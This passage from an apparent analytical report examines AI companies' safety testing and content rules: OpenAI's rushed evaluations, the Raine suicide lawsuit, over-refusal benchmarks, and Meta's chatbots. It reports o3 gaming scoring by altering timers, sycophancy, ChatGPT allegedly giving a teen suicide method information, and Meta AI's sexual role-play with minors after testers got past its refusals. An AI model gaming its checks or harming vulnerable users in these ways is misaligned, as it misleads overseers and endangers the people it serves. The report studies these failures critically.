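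The Financial Times' sources also complained that OpenAI had promised fine-tuning tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. In these tests, testers train a copy of the model on specialised material, such as virology, to see how dangerous a determined expert could make it. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

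The second complaint was that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the company then releases a final version that nobody has tested. How much this matters depends on what changes after the checkpoint. A few more days of the same training may make little difference, but a new reward signal could change the model's behaviour considerably, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o that same month.

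OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

The argument from automation is reasonable, and OpenAI could check it by running its automated tests on the early version of GPT-4 and counting the days they took to find the abilities that people had found after two months. If the tests took only an afternoon, the shorter schedule would look much better. OpenAI was also able to return to fine-tuning later in 2025, when it thought the risk justified the work. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible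 and spent several weeks going over the method with outside reviewers, whose advice led to changes, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

### What outside testers could do in the time

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, has tested several OpenAI models before release. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the launch. It had more time with o3 and its smaller relative, o4-mini. OpenAI reports in the system card for the two models that METR tested earlier checkpoints for 15 days, while The Decoder describes a three-week evaluation. Both figures could be right if METR had access for three weeks and worked on 15 of those days. Either is longer than the "days" described by the Financial Times' sources, but still a small fraction of six months.

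METR nevertheless thought the testing time was short. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. METR expected the model to do better with more effort from testers. Tests of dangerous abilities are supposed to show what a model cannot do. If testers have not learned how to get the best out of a model, its score shows only the least it can do, and a reassuring score may be wrong. METR had the same difficulty with an earlier model, o1-preview. Its abilities did not exceed those of the best public models in METR's tests, but METR could not confidently rule out that it was more capable.

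Even in the limited time it had, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer so that the program appeared to take almost no time. Testers can find a fault this common quickly, but in a short test they are likely to miss a much rarer one. A test of 300 attempts has a 95% chance of revealing misbehavior that occurs in 1% of attempts, but only a 0.3% chance if it occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

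METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. It also did not think that a longer testing period before launch would be enough, and wrote that testing a model's abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". It recommended also testing models during development. This would ease the conflict with the launch date, since testers could begin months earlier.

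Outside testers' publications are not wholly independent of OpenAI. The sample contract that OpenAI released in November 2025 requires testers to get written approval before publishing their findings. OpenAI says it reviews findings to protect confidential information and check facts, and that it never makes payment depend on the results. METR published its remark about the short testing time, which suggests that OpenAI does not suppress all criticism, but readers cannot tell whether it has removed other material.

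### How much a week can find

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much a shorter test might miss. Suppose that a model has one hidden danger, that testers would need 60 days on average to find it, and that they have the same chance of finding it on each day they are still looking. The chance that they have found it after *t* days is then 1 − *e*^(−*t*/60), where *e* is about 2.718.

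| Days of testing | Chance of finding the danger |
|---|---|
| 7 | 11% |
| 15 | 22% |
| 60 | 63% |
| 180 | 95% |

More testers or faster tools would make a short test more likely to find the danger. Twice as many testers, working independently, would cut the average time to find it to 30 days and raise the chance of finding it within a week from 11% to 21%. Automated tests that worked ten times as fast as people would cut the average to 6 days and raise the chance to 69%. Testing would have to be about 26 times as fast for a week to match 180 days at the original pace. A computer that runs thousands of conversations at once could easily reach that speed for some dangers.

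Automation can only speed up the search for dangers that somebody has written a test for. Suppose it makes the search 26 times faster for 60% of possible dangers, and people search for the rest at the old pace. A week of testing would then find the danger 61% of the time, and even infinitely fast computers would raise this only to 64%. Adding testers has a similar limit if they all try the same ideas.

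Assuming a constant rate can overstate or understate how much a short test finds. If testers need ten days to learn how to use an unfamiliar model, as METR's experience suggests they might, they find nothing in a week but still find the danger 94% of the time in 180 days. A short test finds more if some dangers are obvious. If half of all dangers take 5 days to find on average and the other half take 115, the overall average is still 60 days, but testers find 41% of the dangers in a week and about 90% in 180 days. They would find nearly all the remaining obvious dangers in the next few weeks, but most of the subtle ones would still be undetected after two months.

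The calculation also omits the time needed to respond to a danger. If testers find one on the sixth day of a seven-day test, the company has one day to fix it, postpone the launch or fall back on an older model, compared with four months if they find it two months into a six-month test.

### GPT-4 in India without a review

Rosie Campbell told the jury in Musk's suit that Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had carried out the required review. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

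According to Madhyamam's account of an investigation by The New Yorker, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft seems to have gone ahead with the test in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. A rule that binds only one company does little if a partner with its own commercial interests can release the same model.

It is less clear whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, concealed the release. Tasha McCauley, then a director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The Florida Attorney General treats a similar omission at a December 2022 meeting as a failure to inform the board. But Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the release at the time, and if Altman did not know about it, he could not have told the board.

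Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in these tests, and confirmed it only after The New Yorker published its findings. In 2023, the company had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". That may well have been true of 2020, but the company did not mention that it later added a much newer model to the tests.

In February 2023, Bing's chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered Sydney months earlier. If GPT-4 was behind some of those conversations, a review might have caught the problem before the public saw it. The case is also a poor example of companies learning from early releases, because Microsoft had months of experience in India and the chatbot still behaved strangely when it reached Americans.

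Florida's lawyers also quote a message relevant to Murati's testimony about a different model and a skipped review. When someone asked OpenAI's general counsel whether he had advised that a 2023 model needed no safety review, he replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression". The quotation comes from The New Yorker. If it is accurate, it supports Murati's account, and a message written at the time is better evidence than a memory three years later. It does not show why Altman said what he did.

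### Safety reports that came late

Developers may also be rushing when they start selling a model before publishing its system card, which Google and xAI call a model card. GPT-4o was an early example, and several more followed in 2025.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 |
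| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned at launch |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 |

OpenAI, Google and xAI gave different explanations for releasing products before publishing safety results. OpenAI said it had tested Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, before offering it to its highest-paying subscribers. It published the tool's system card, which describes its safety testing, on the day it extended the tool to cheaper plans. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said documentation would follow, but it opened that version to free users within a week. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results until August.

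OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. This makes sense for the risk of biological weapons, since a weaker model is unlikely to help an attacker more than a stronger one already on sale. But it is a poor reason to skip a report on behaviour, because models that aren't at the frontier can still behave badly, as GPT-4o did after the sycophantic update OpenAI released ten days after GPT-4.1.

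When a company publishes a system card after launch, outsiders lose the chance to spot a missing test before millions of people start using the model. The delay doesn't show that the company did fewer tests, because it may have finished testing before launch and written up the results afterward. Companies can avoid this delay. OpenAI published the system card for o3 and o4-mini on launch day, including METR's finding that o3 sometimes cheated.

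### Whether a shortened test has hurt anyone

No public evidence links an injury to a shortened safety test. Florida's complaint comes closest. Shortly after describing GPT-4o's week of testing, it lists people who used the model "to devastating effect", including Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking, who both killed themselves.

To connect the shortened testing to the harm, the state would have to show that longer testing would have revealed the fault. As far as is known, the shortened evaluations concerned catastrophic risks. Another month of checking whether GPT-4o could help someone make a pathogen would have revealed little about how it treated a suicidal teenager over hundreds of messages. The state alleges, however, that staff wanted the extra time to study how the system might harm users, which could include such conversations. A document listing the tests they wanted to run would make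 the state's argument much stronger.

OpenAI also updated GPT-4o repeatedly between its launch and Raine's death in April 2025, so testers in May 2024 did not have the version he was using that spring. Even if they had found that the model tended to go along with suicidal users, someone would have had to treat that as a reason to delay. A year after the launch, OpenAI released an update that its own testers had doubts about, even though it had no known deadline to meet.

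The lack of a known disaster is not very reassuring. The tests that OpenAI hurried were meant to find rare and extreme dangers, and a model could have a dangerous ability for years before anyone tried to use it. Even after an attack, investigators might not learn that a chatbot had helped, or that another two weeks of testing would have revealed the ability.

### What testing logs would settle

The shortest testing times all come from unnamed sources, and companies rarely publish their own. OpenAI's clearest recent figure is for a pause in training. In August 2026, it wrote that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next while it strengthened its training environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run remained on hold. This shows that OpenAI sometimes accepts a delay for safety, but the length of a training pause cannot be compared with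 GPT-4's six months of testing or GPT-4o's week. To allow a comparison, OpenAI would have to publish when testers received the final version of each model and when someone approved its release.

A testing log could record both dates, along with the version each team tested, the hours it spent and the tests it planned but dropped. Readers could then tell whether "days" meant three people for a weekend or a hundred people and a large automated system for a week. They could also see how much a model had changed between the checkpoint and the release, which would settle most of the argument about whether the two are nearly identical.

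The most informative entries would be the dates when testers found each serious problem. If they found twelve in the first week, three in the second and none in the third, a fourth week would probably have added little, and the company could reasonably have launched. If they found five each week, they were still finding problems at the same rate when the launch date arrived, and users presumably found the rest. A company could publish these dates without describing the problems, so they would give attackers little help.

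A log of tests would establish the motive only if it included requests for more time and the answers to them. If OpenAI's records for May 2024 contained a request for two more weeks and a reply that mentioned Google, Florida would have evidence for what it now only alleges. If they showed that the testers had finished, reported nothing alarming and asked for no extension, OpenAI's claim that it did not cut corners would be much easier to believe.

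## ChatGPT's looser rules on self-harm, images and adult content

A company can also make a model less safe by loosening the rules on what the model refuses to do. OpenAI relaxed several of ChatGPT's rules in 2024 and 2025, and critics say it did so to attract users and keep them talking. Whether these changes hurt anyone depends on what the old rules had prevented. Suicide is the hardest subject to judge, because a chatbot can do harm either by answering or by refusing to talk.

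### Adam Raine and the case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC prepared for his parents in October 2025, he first mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in late autumn 2024. The lawyers allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods, and that it discouraged him from letting his family see a sign of what he was planning and offered to help him write a farewell note. He died on 11 April 2025, aged 16.

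In its first complaint, the family accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market. In the amended version, it also alleged that OpenAI deliberately removed protections against suicide. According to the family, ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but OpenAI replaced the refusals, in two steps, with instructions to keep talking, because refusals cut conversations short and weakened users' attachment to the chatbot. The family's lawyers point out that the first step came five days before GPT-4o's launch, when OpenAI was competing with Google, and that the company's valuation then rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. But they rely on OpenAI's published documents to describe the rule changes and quote no internal message explaining them, so the motive is only alleged.

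OpenAI told the court that Raine's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. He also told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help, according to the court filing quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

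OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted his chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed.

Both sides could be right about the chats. Someone who sends a chatbot hundreds of messages a day could receive both 100 referrals to a crisis line and dangerous information. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out that ChatGPT made matters worse, and people with such thoughts are the ones these rules are supposed to protect.

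### What the three sets of rules required

The family's lawyers rely on three documents, but their reading is often stricter or looser than the text.

| Document | What OpenAI wrote about self-harm | How the family's lawyers read it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts it | Refuse any discussion of it |
| Model Spec of 8 May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable it. By default, listen, offer crisis resources and stay in the conversation | Staying in the conversation comes first |
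| Model Spec of 12 February 2025 | Must not encourage or enable it. By default, respond with empathy and never quit the conversation | Merely take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm |

Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for the kinds of inappropriate content listed in the 2022 guidelines. The guidelines did not clearly require it to refuse a person who writes that they want to die, because that person is not asking for content that promotes suicide. However, the word "depicts" is broad, and the people who prepared ChatGPT's training examples may have refused almost anything about suicide. The lawyers overstate the rule, but they could be right about how ChatGPT behaved in 2022.

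OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) distinguished rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm was a rule, and the instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" was a default. The lawyers are therefore wrong to call engagement the primary directive, since the self-harm rule took precedence over it.

They also say that the two instructions contradict each other, but a model can decline to give information without ending the conversation. OpenAI (2025) gave an example in the February edition, in which a user asks how to commit suicide. In the approved answer, the model refuses, expresses concern, gives a crisis line number and offers to keep listening. OpenAI classed it as a violation to tell a suicidal user that the subject is uncomfortable and suggest another.

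The lawyers' account of the February edition is the least accurate. They say that OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content", but the May 2024 edition had no category of that name. OpenAI kept the ban on encouraging self-harm at the highest level of authority, though *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint for journalists, goes further than the lawyers and claims that OpenAI downgraded it to an instruction to take care. The passage about imminent harm is a separate rule, which OpenAI illustrated with a gas leak and unsafe scaffolding. The section headed "Take extra care in risky situations" also contained the ban on helping with crimes, so placing self-harm there did not make it a minor matter.

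The lawyers have a better argument about the instruction to keep talking. In February, OpenAI strengthened it from saying the model "should not" change or quit the conversation to saying it should "never" do so. OpenAI set no limit for a teenager who talked to ChatGPT for hours every night, and did not explain when the model should urge him to stop and find a person. In the same edition, OpenAI told the model never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. That instruction concerned illegal requests, but a model might also apply it to self-harm, where a counsellor would ask about intent directly.

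### Whether ChatGPT had learned the published rules

Even read correctly, the Model Spec does not show how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. The 2022 guidelines are the best evidence of that, since *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* describes them as used in training. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although it had based parts of the Spec on earlier training documents. GPT-4o came out five days later, so OpenAI could not have trained the launch version on the finished text.

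The supportive approach may have been much older. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. If that is true, flat refusals ended more than a year before GPT-4o's launch, and the five-day gap reflects only when OpenAI published its rules. However, OpenAI gave this account on the day the Raines sued.

The same problem applies to the February revision, which could have affected ChatGPT in February, in May or hardly at all. OpenAI warned in the document that its models did not yet fully reflect it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explained that it usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It added that training can accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, cannot cover every situation, and may produce the right answers for the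 wrong reasons.

The family's lawyers try to show the revision's effect from Raine's use of ChatGPT. They count a few dozen chats a day in January, 200 in March and 300 in April, and say the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 11% and then 17%. But they also allege that ChatGPT was giving him information about methods in January, before the revision. A teenager whose condition was getting worse would probably have talked more, and more often about self-harm, under either set of rules. OpenAI also released a new version of GPT-4o on 27 March, one of those that Altman called too sycophantic, and that release might explain some of what happened in Raine's last two weeks.

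Another explanation is that the rule was strict enough but ChatGPT failed to follow it. The complaint cites test results from the system card for GPT-5, a later model, in which GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to 100% of single questions about self-harm instructions but only 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may have used harder questions, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. The lawyers call this a distraction, and say that ChatGPT sometimes gave Raine no warning even in the first exchange.

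OpenAI's automatic filters could also fail. According to the complaint, the company's moderation tool rated the self-harm risk of a photograph Raine sent on his last night at 0%, although the photograph showed what he was preparing to do. A stricter refusal policy would not have helped if the system did not recognise the danger. Commercial pressure could still have contributed to these failures through rushed testing or training the model to win users' approval, but that is a separate claim from the one that it led OpenAI to loosen its rules.

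### Discussing suicide without giving dangerous information

The family's lawyers criticise OpenAI for not bringing back the outright refusal. Bringing it back would protect people only if refusing to talk about suicide were safer than talking about it, and guidance for human helpers suggests it isn't. The US National Institute of Mental Health advises people to ask directly about suicide, listen, keep the person away from dangerous means and connect them with help. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts from asking.

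A researcher quoted in Purtill's *AI searches gave self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent, researchers find* said that suicidal episodes are often brief and that withholding the means during them can save lives. The evidence therefore supports letting users talk openly about their feelings while strictly limiting information about methods, which is roughly the policy OpenAI published.

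Ryan McBain, a researcher at RAND, and his colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that he was "relatively pleasantly surprised" at how regularly the chatbots refused the six most dangerous questions, though their answers to slightly less direct ones varied. One co-author criticised replies that only give a hotline number. The researchers wanted chatbots to refuse dangerous requests but also to do more for the person asking.

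It is unclear how much guidance written for people applies to a chatbot, which cannot sit with someone or visit the next day. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human, cannot give the support the person needs, and wants them to contact someone they trust or a crisis line. This is stricter than OpenAI's policy but kinder than "I can't answer that". However, Partnership on AI (2026) points out that millions of people rely on chatbots as their main or only mental health support, and many of them have never had treatment. If ChatGPT ends the conversation, some of them may talk to nobody.

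OpenAI has kept the supportive approach and extended it. On 27 October 2025, five days after the family announced its amended complaint, OpenAI (2025) published an edition that also required the model to respond to indirect signs of danger, such as a user's remark that everyone would be better off without them. It added delusions and mania to the rule on self-harm and kept the instruction never to change or quit the conversation. That December, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put their safety first even when it conflicts with other goals.

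The lawyers regard the missing refusal rule as proof that OpenAI still puts engagement first. But a company that followed the clinical evidence would also have had ChatGPT continue the conversation. The two motives would lead to different rules for very long conversations, because a company concerned only with engagement would have no reason to interrupt them. OpenAI says ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions, though users can easily dismiss these suggestions.

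### Intellectual freedom and images

Most of the February 2025 revision to OpenAI's Model Spec dealt with topics other than suicide. OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that it wanted people to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping safeguards against real harm. The company now classed refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way a model might improperly steer its users. It also reserved its absolute ban for sexual content involving minors, and allowed erotica and gore in contexts such as science, history and creative work. The blogger thezvi judged in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rules on sexual content had become considerably looser.

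A sentence elsewhere in the document suggests OpenAI knew that a company with strict rules could lose customers. OpenAI gave developers who build on its models wide freedom to set their own rules, trusting that those who restricted their users too much would "be less competitive in an open market". The same reasoning presumably applies to ChatGPT. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted to please the new Trump administration. The company denied this. Any of the three motives could have led to the same text.

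OpenAI relaxed its image rules the following month, when it added a new image generator to GPT-4o. Joanne Jang of the Model Behavior team wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise attempt to prevent real-world harm. ChatGPT could now draw adult public figures unless they opted out, and could show hateful symbols in educational contexts. It could also carry out requests that OpenAI had previously treated as offensive, such as making a person in a picture look heavier. OpenAI kept stronger protections for images of children.

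Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create. That is a good argument for allowing political satire, but a weaker one for allowing a realistic picture of a private person who never agreed to it. An opt-out also leaves it to public figures to object, and they may learn about the pictures only after they have spread.

There is some evidence of competition. Google had made a similar image feature available to developers about two weeks earlier, and Altman said a few days after OpenAI's launch that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. But the craze at the time was for turning photographs into cartoons in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese film company, and this did not require looser rules on public figures or hateful symbols. The growth shows that the image generator was valuable to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that the looser rules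 were.

### The plan for erotica

In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was looking for a way to offer erotica to adults while forbidding sexual deepfakes. On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December, following the principle "treat adult users like adults".

He gave a broader explanation in the same post, which the Raines' lawyers reproduce in their complaint. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company had now reduced the serious problems and could relax most restrictions, but he published no figures showing this reduction. He also promised a personality more like the one people had enjoyed in GPT-4o, but only for those who wanted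 it, and "not because we are usage-maxxing".

Altman had described the commercial attraction of sexual content two months earlier. When the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him for a decision that was good for the world but not for winning the race, he replied that OpenAI had not yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. The remark shows that he expected sexual content to increase use and thought OpenAI deserved some credit for doing without it, though he may have been partly joking, and such an avatar is not the same product as text erotica.

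The Model Spec that OpenAI published two weeks after the announcement still barred erotica outside special contexts. OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to early 2026. In March, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. OpenAI had expected the change to be popular, so the reversal shows that commercial pressure can work against looser rules as well as for them. It is not evidence that safety prevailed over money, because investors may have worried mainly about the company's reputation.

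### How often models refuse without need

OpenAI's defenders need evidence that the old rules refused many people for no good reason. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023), one of the best-known tests of this problem, contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, refused 38% of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%. Over-refusal was therefore a real fault in some models, but a much smaller one in OpenAI's best model of 2023. The questions were designed to cause mistakes, so the rate in ordinary use was probably lower.

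A larger test supports the critics in one respect. In *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues wrote tens of thousands of harmless prompts that a model might wrongly reject, and compared models' responses to these with their responses to harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too, although the relationship was not perfect. A company that simply makes its model less cautious should therefore expect to lose some protection.

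Neither test can settle the dispute about self-harm. Both count refusing a harmless question as an error, but the right response to a person in distress often combines refusal with help.

### Training models to give partial answers

OpenAI tried to make such mixed responses easier to train. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by Yuan and colleagues at the company, describes the method it used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. This works badly for questions with both good and bad uses, because the model has to guess what the user wants. The new method assesses the answer instead, so a model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out details that would make an attack possible.

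During training, the reward is roughly an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety. Suppose a model can respond to a question with a dangerous use by giving full instructions, a partial answer or a flat refusal. The scores are invented, and the last two columns compare multiplying them with taking a weighted average in which helpfulness counts for 80%.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted average | Product |
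|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

With the weighted average, the dangerous answer scores highest because its helpfulness makes up for its lack of safety. Multiplying the scores instead gives any answer with a zero for safety a total of zero, however helpful it is. The flat refusal also scores lower than the partial answer, so the product rewards the model for finding something useful it can safely offer.

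Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had trained with the older method. They also trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method. The new method made answers more helpful and safer, especially for questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The unsafe answers that remained tended to be less harmful. The second comparison matters more because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. The results are good evidence that a model can give fewer flat refusals without becoming less safe, though they come from OpenAI's own tests.

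The method depends on a grader that can identify unsafe answers. A sympathetic reply can look harmless by itself but be dangerous after months of conversation in which a teenager has described his plans. The result for questions about biology or computer security therefore does not show that the method would have protected Raine.

OpenAI wrote the same approach into its October 2025 Model Spec. In the February version, the approved answer to a request for a pamphlet recruiting young people to the terrorist group ISIS was a one-line refusal. In the October version, the approved answer still refused but offered to explain the warning signs of recruitment and how families can respond. In another new example, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, and the model declines to discuss weapons but offers to go through general engineering steps for activating a device remotely. A flat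 refusal would probably have been better there.

### Data that would separate a correction from a concession

Loosening a rule is a correction if it helps people ChatGPT needlessly refused under the old rule and adds little danger, but it is a concession if the company accepts more danger to gain users. To tell which it is, researchers would need to count needless refusals and dangerous answers separately for subjects such as self-harm, politics and images of real people. In an overall average, a large drop in needless refusals about politics could hide a serious rise in dangerous answers about suicide.

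They would also have to separate the effect of the rules from that of a better model. OpenAI could do this by training copies of an old and a new model on each set of rules. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Model | Rules | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30% | 2% |
| Old | New | 10% | 8% |
| New | Old | 12% | 1% |
| New | New | 4% | 3% |

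The third row shows that the better model would have achieved most of the reduction in needless refusals under the old rules, while also giving fewer dangerous answers. The looser rules reduced needless refusals by a further 8 percentage points but tripled the dangerous answers, which might be a good trade for rude jokes but a terrible one for suicide. If OpenAI published only the first and last rows, the change would look excellent, with far fewer needless refusals and only one more dangerous answer in every hundred.

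OpenAI has published some of the data needed for such a comparison. In March 2026 it released tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, along with results for older models. It acknowledged judging those older models partly by rules written after them. The tests also cover a long document with a small number of examples, so they are unlikely to reveal much about a conversation with hundreds of messages.

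For self-harm, the most useful study would compare what people do after different responses. Under clinical supervision, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot that gives only a crisis number, one that listens but refuses to give information about methods, or one that also helps them contact a person and then ends the conversation. They could measure how many people reached help and how they felt a day and a month later. If the second chatbot kept people talking longest but the third got more of them to a counsellor, OpenAI would have to choose between engagement and safety.

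As with the April 2025 update, evidence of the motive is more likely to be in OpenAI's internal messages, in this case the ones proposing the instruction not to quit the conversation. They would support OpenAI if they cited clinical advice, or the family if they forecast longer sessions. The training dates matter just as much, because if ChatGPT stopped giving flat refusals in early 2023, the family's lawyers have been looking for the decision in the wrong year.

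## Permissive chatbots and image tools at Meta and xAI

OpenAI shelved its plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, but Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released sexual products after their own staff had warned them of the dangers. The dispute at Meta is mainly about chatbots that held romantic conversations with minors, while the one at xAI is about flirtatious companion characters and a tool that undressed people in photographs. The heads of both companies have also objected to restrictions on principle, which could explain some of these decisions even if the companies weren't trying to win users.

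### Meta's cautious chatbot and the order to loosen it

Meta at first strictly limited racy conversation, which suited a company that depends on advertisers and has users of all ages. At the 2023 Defcon hacker conference, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports that Meta's chatbot was far less likely to do so than its rivals', but also more boring. Product managers then told staff that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta loosened its rules and exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

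Staff warned that this would give adults access to sexualised characters posing as minors, and minors access to chatbots willing to engage in sexual role-play, but Meta went ahead. In autumn 2024, Zuckerberg criticised managers for building humanlike companions too slowly and asked why the guardrails had to be so strict. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. Few remarks in these cases link looser rules to competition so directly. But the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

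Safety staff lobbied Meta to stop its characters from impersonating minors and to keep underage users away from any chatbot capable of sexual role-play. Zuckerberg initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. In late 2024, after more senior executives had joined the campaign, he agreed to bar users registered as teenagers from chatbots created by other users. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over.

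The Journal began testing the chatbots in January 2025 and held hundreds of conversations with them. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first or changed the subject, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Meta called the tests manipulative and said that such use was "hypothetical". The tests cannot show how often real teenagers had these conversations. But the testers' method was not sophisticated, and a Meta employee had already warned colleagues that the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts, even if the user claimed to be 13.

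After seeing the results, Meta stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. This restriction depended on the age in the user's account, and Meta AI often still allowed such role-play when users only said they were underage. Meta also sharply limited explicit conversations in the voices of celebrities, some of whom it had paid millions of dollars.

Part of the loosening was arguably justified. Adults may reasonably want a romantic story, and a chatbot that avoids the whole subject is probably too strict. But Meta could have allowed romantic role-play for adults while blocking it for minors, as its safety staff suggested.

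### Written permission for romantic chats with children

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots (Willison, 2025). These rules are therefore better evidence about training than OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI usually writes before its models behave as the Spec describes.

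Under one rule in Meta's AI guidelines, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although describing sexual actions to a child during role-play was unacceptable, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic talk with minors after Reuters asked about them, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

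Meta said that the rule was inconsistent with its broader policies. A 200-page document can contain mistakes, but several departments would have had to miss this one. The rule also carefully limited what it permitted, so someone had evidently considered how far a chatbot should go with a child.

The same document let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The Decoder connected the rules with Meta's effort to answer complaints about "woke AI", for which Meta had hired a right-wing activist. That could explain the passage on race, but it doesn't explain the one on children well, since complaints about political bias have little to do with whether a chatbot should flirt with children. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material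 differs from producing it. Meta had long defended its platforms as places where other people speak, but the chatbots' replies came from its own product.

### The New Mexico documents and judgment

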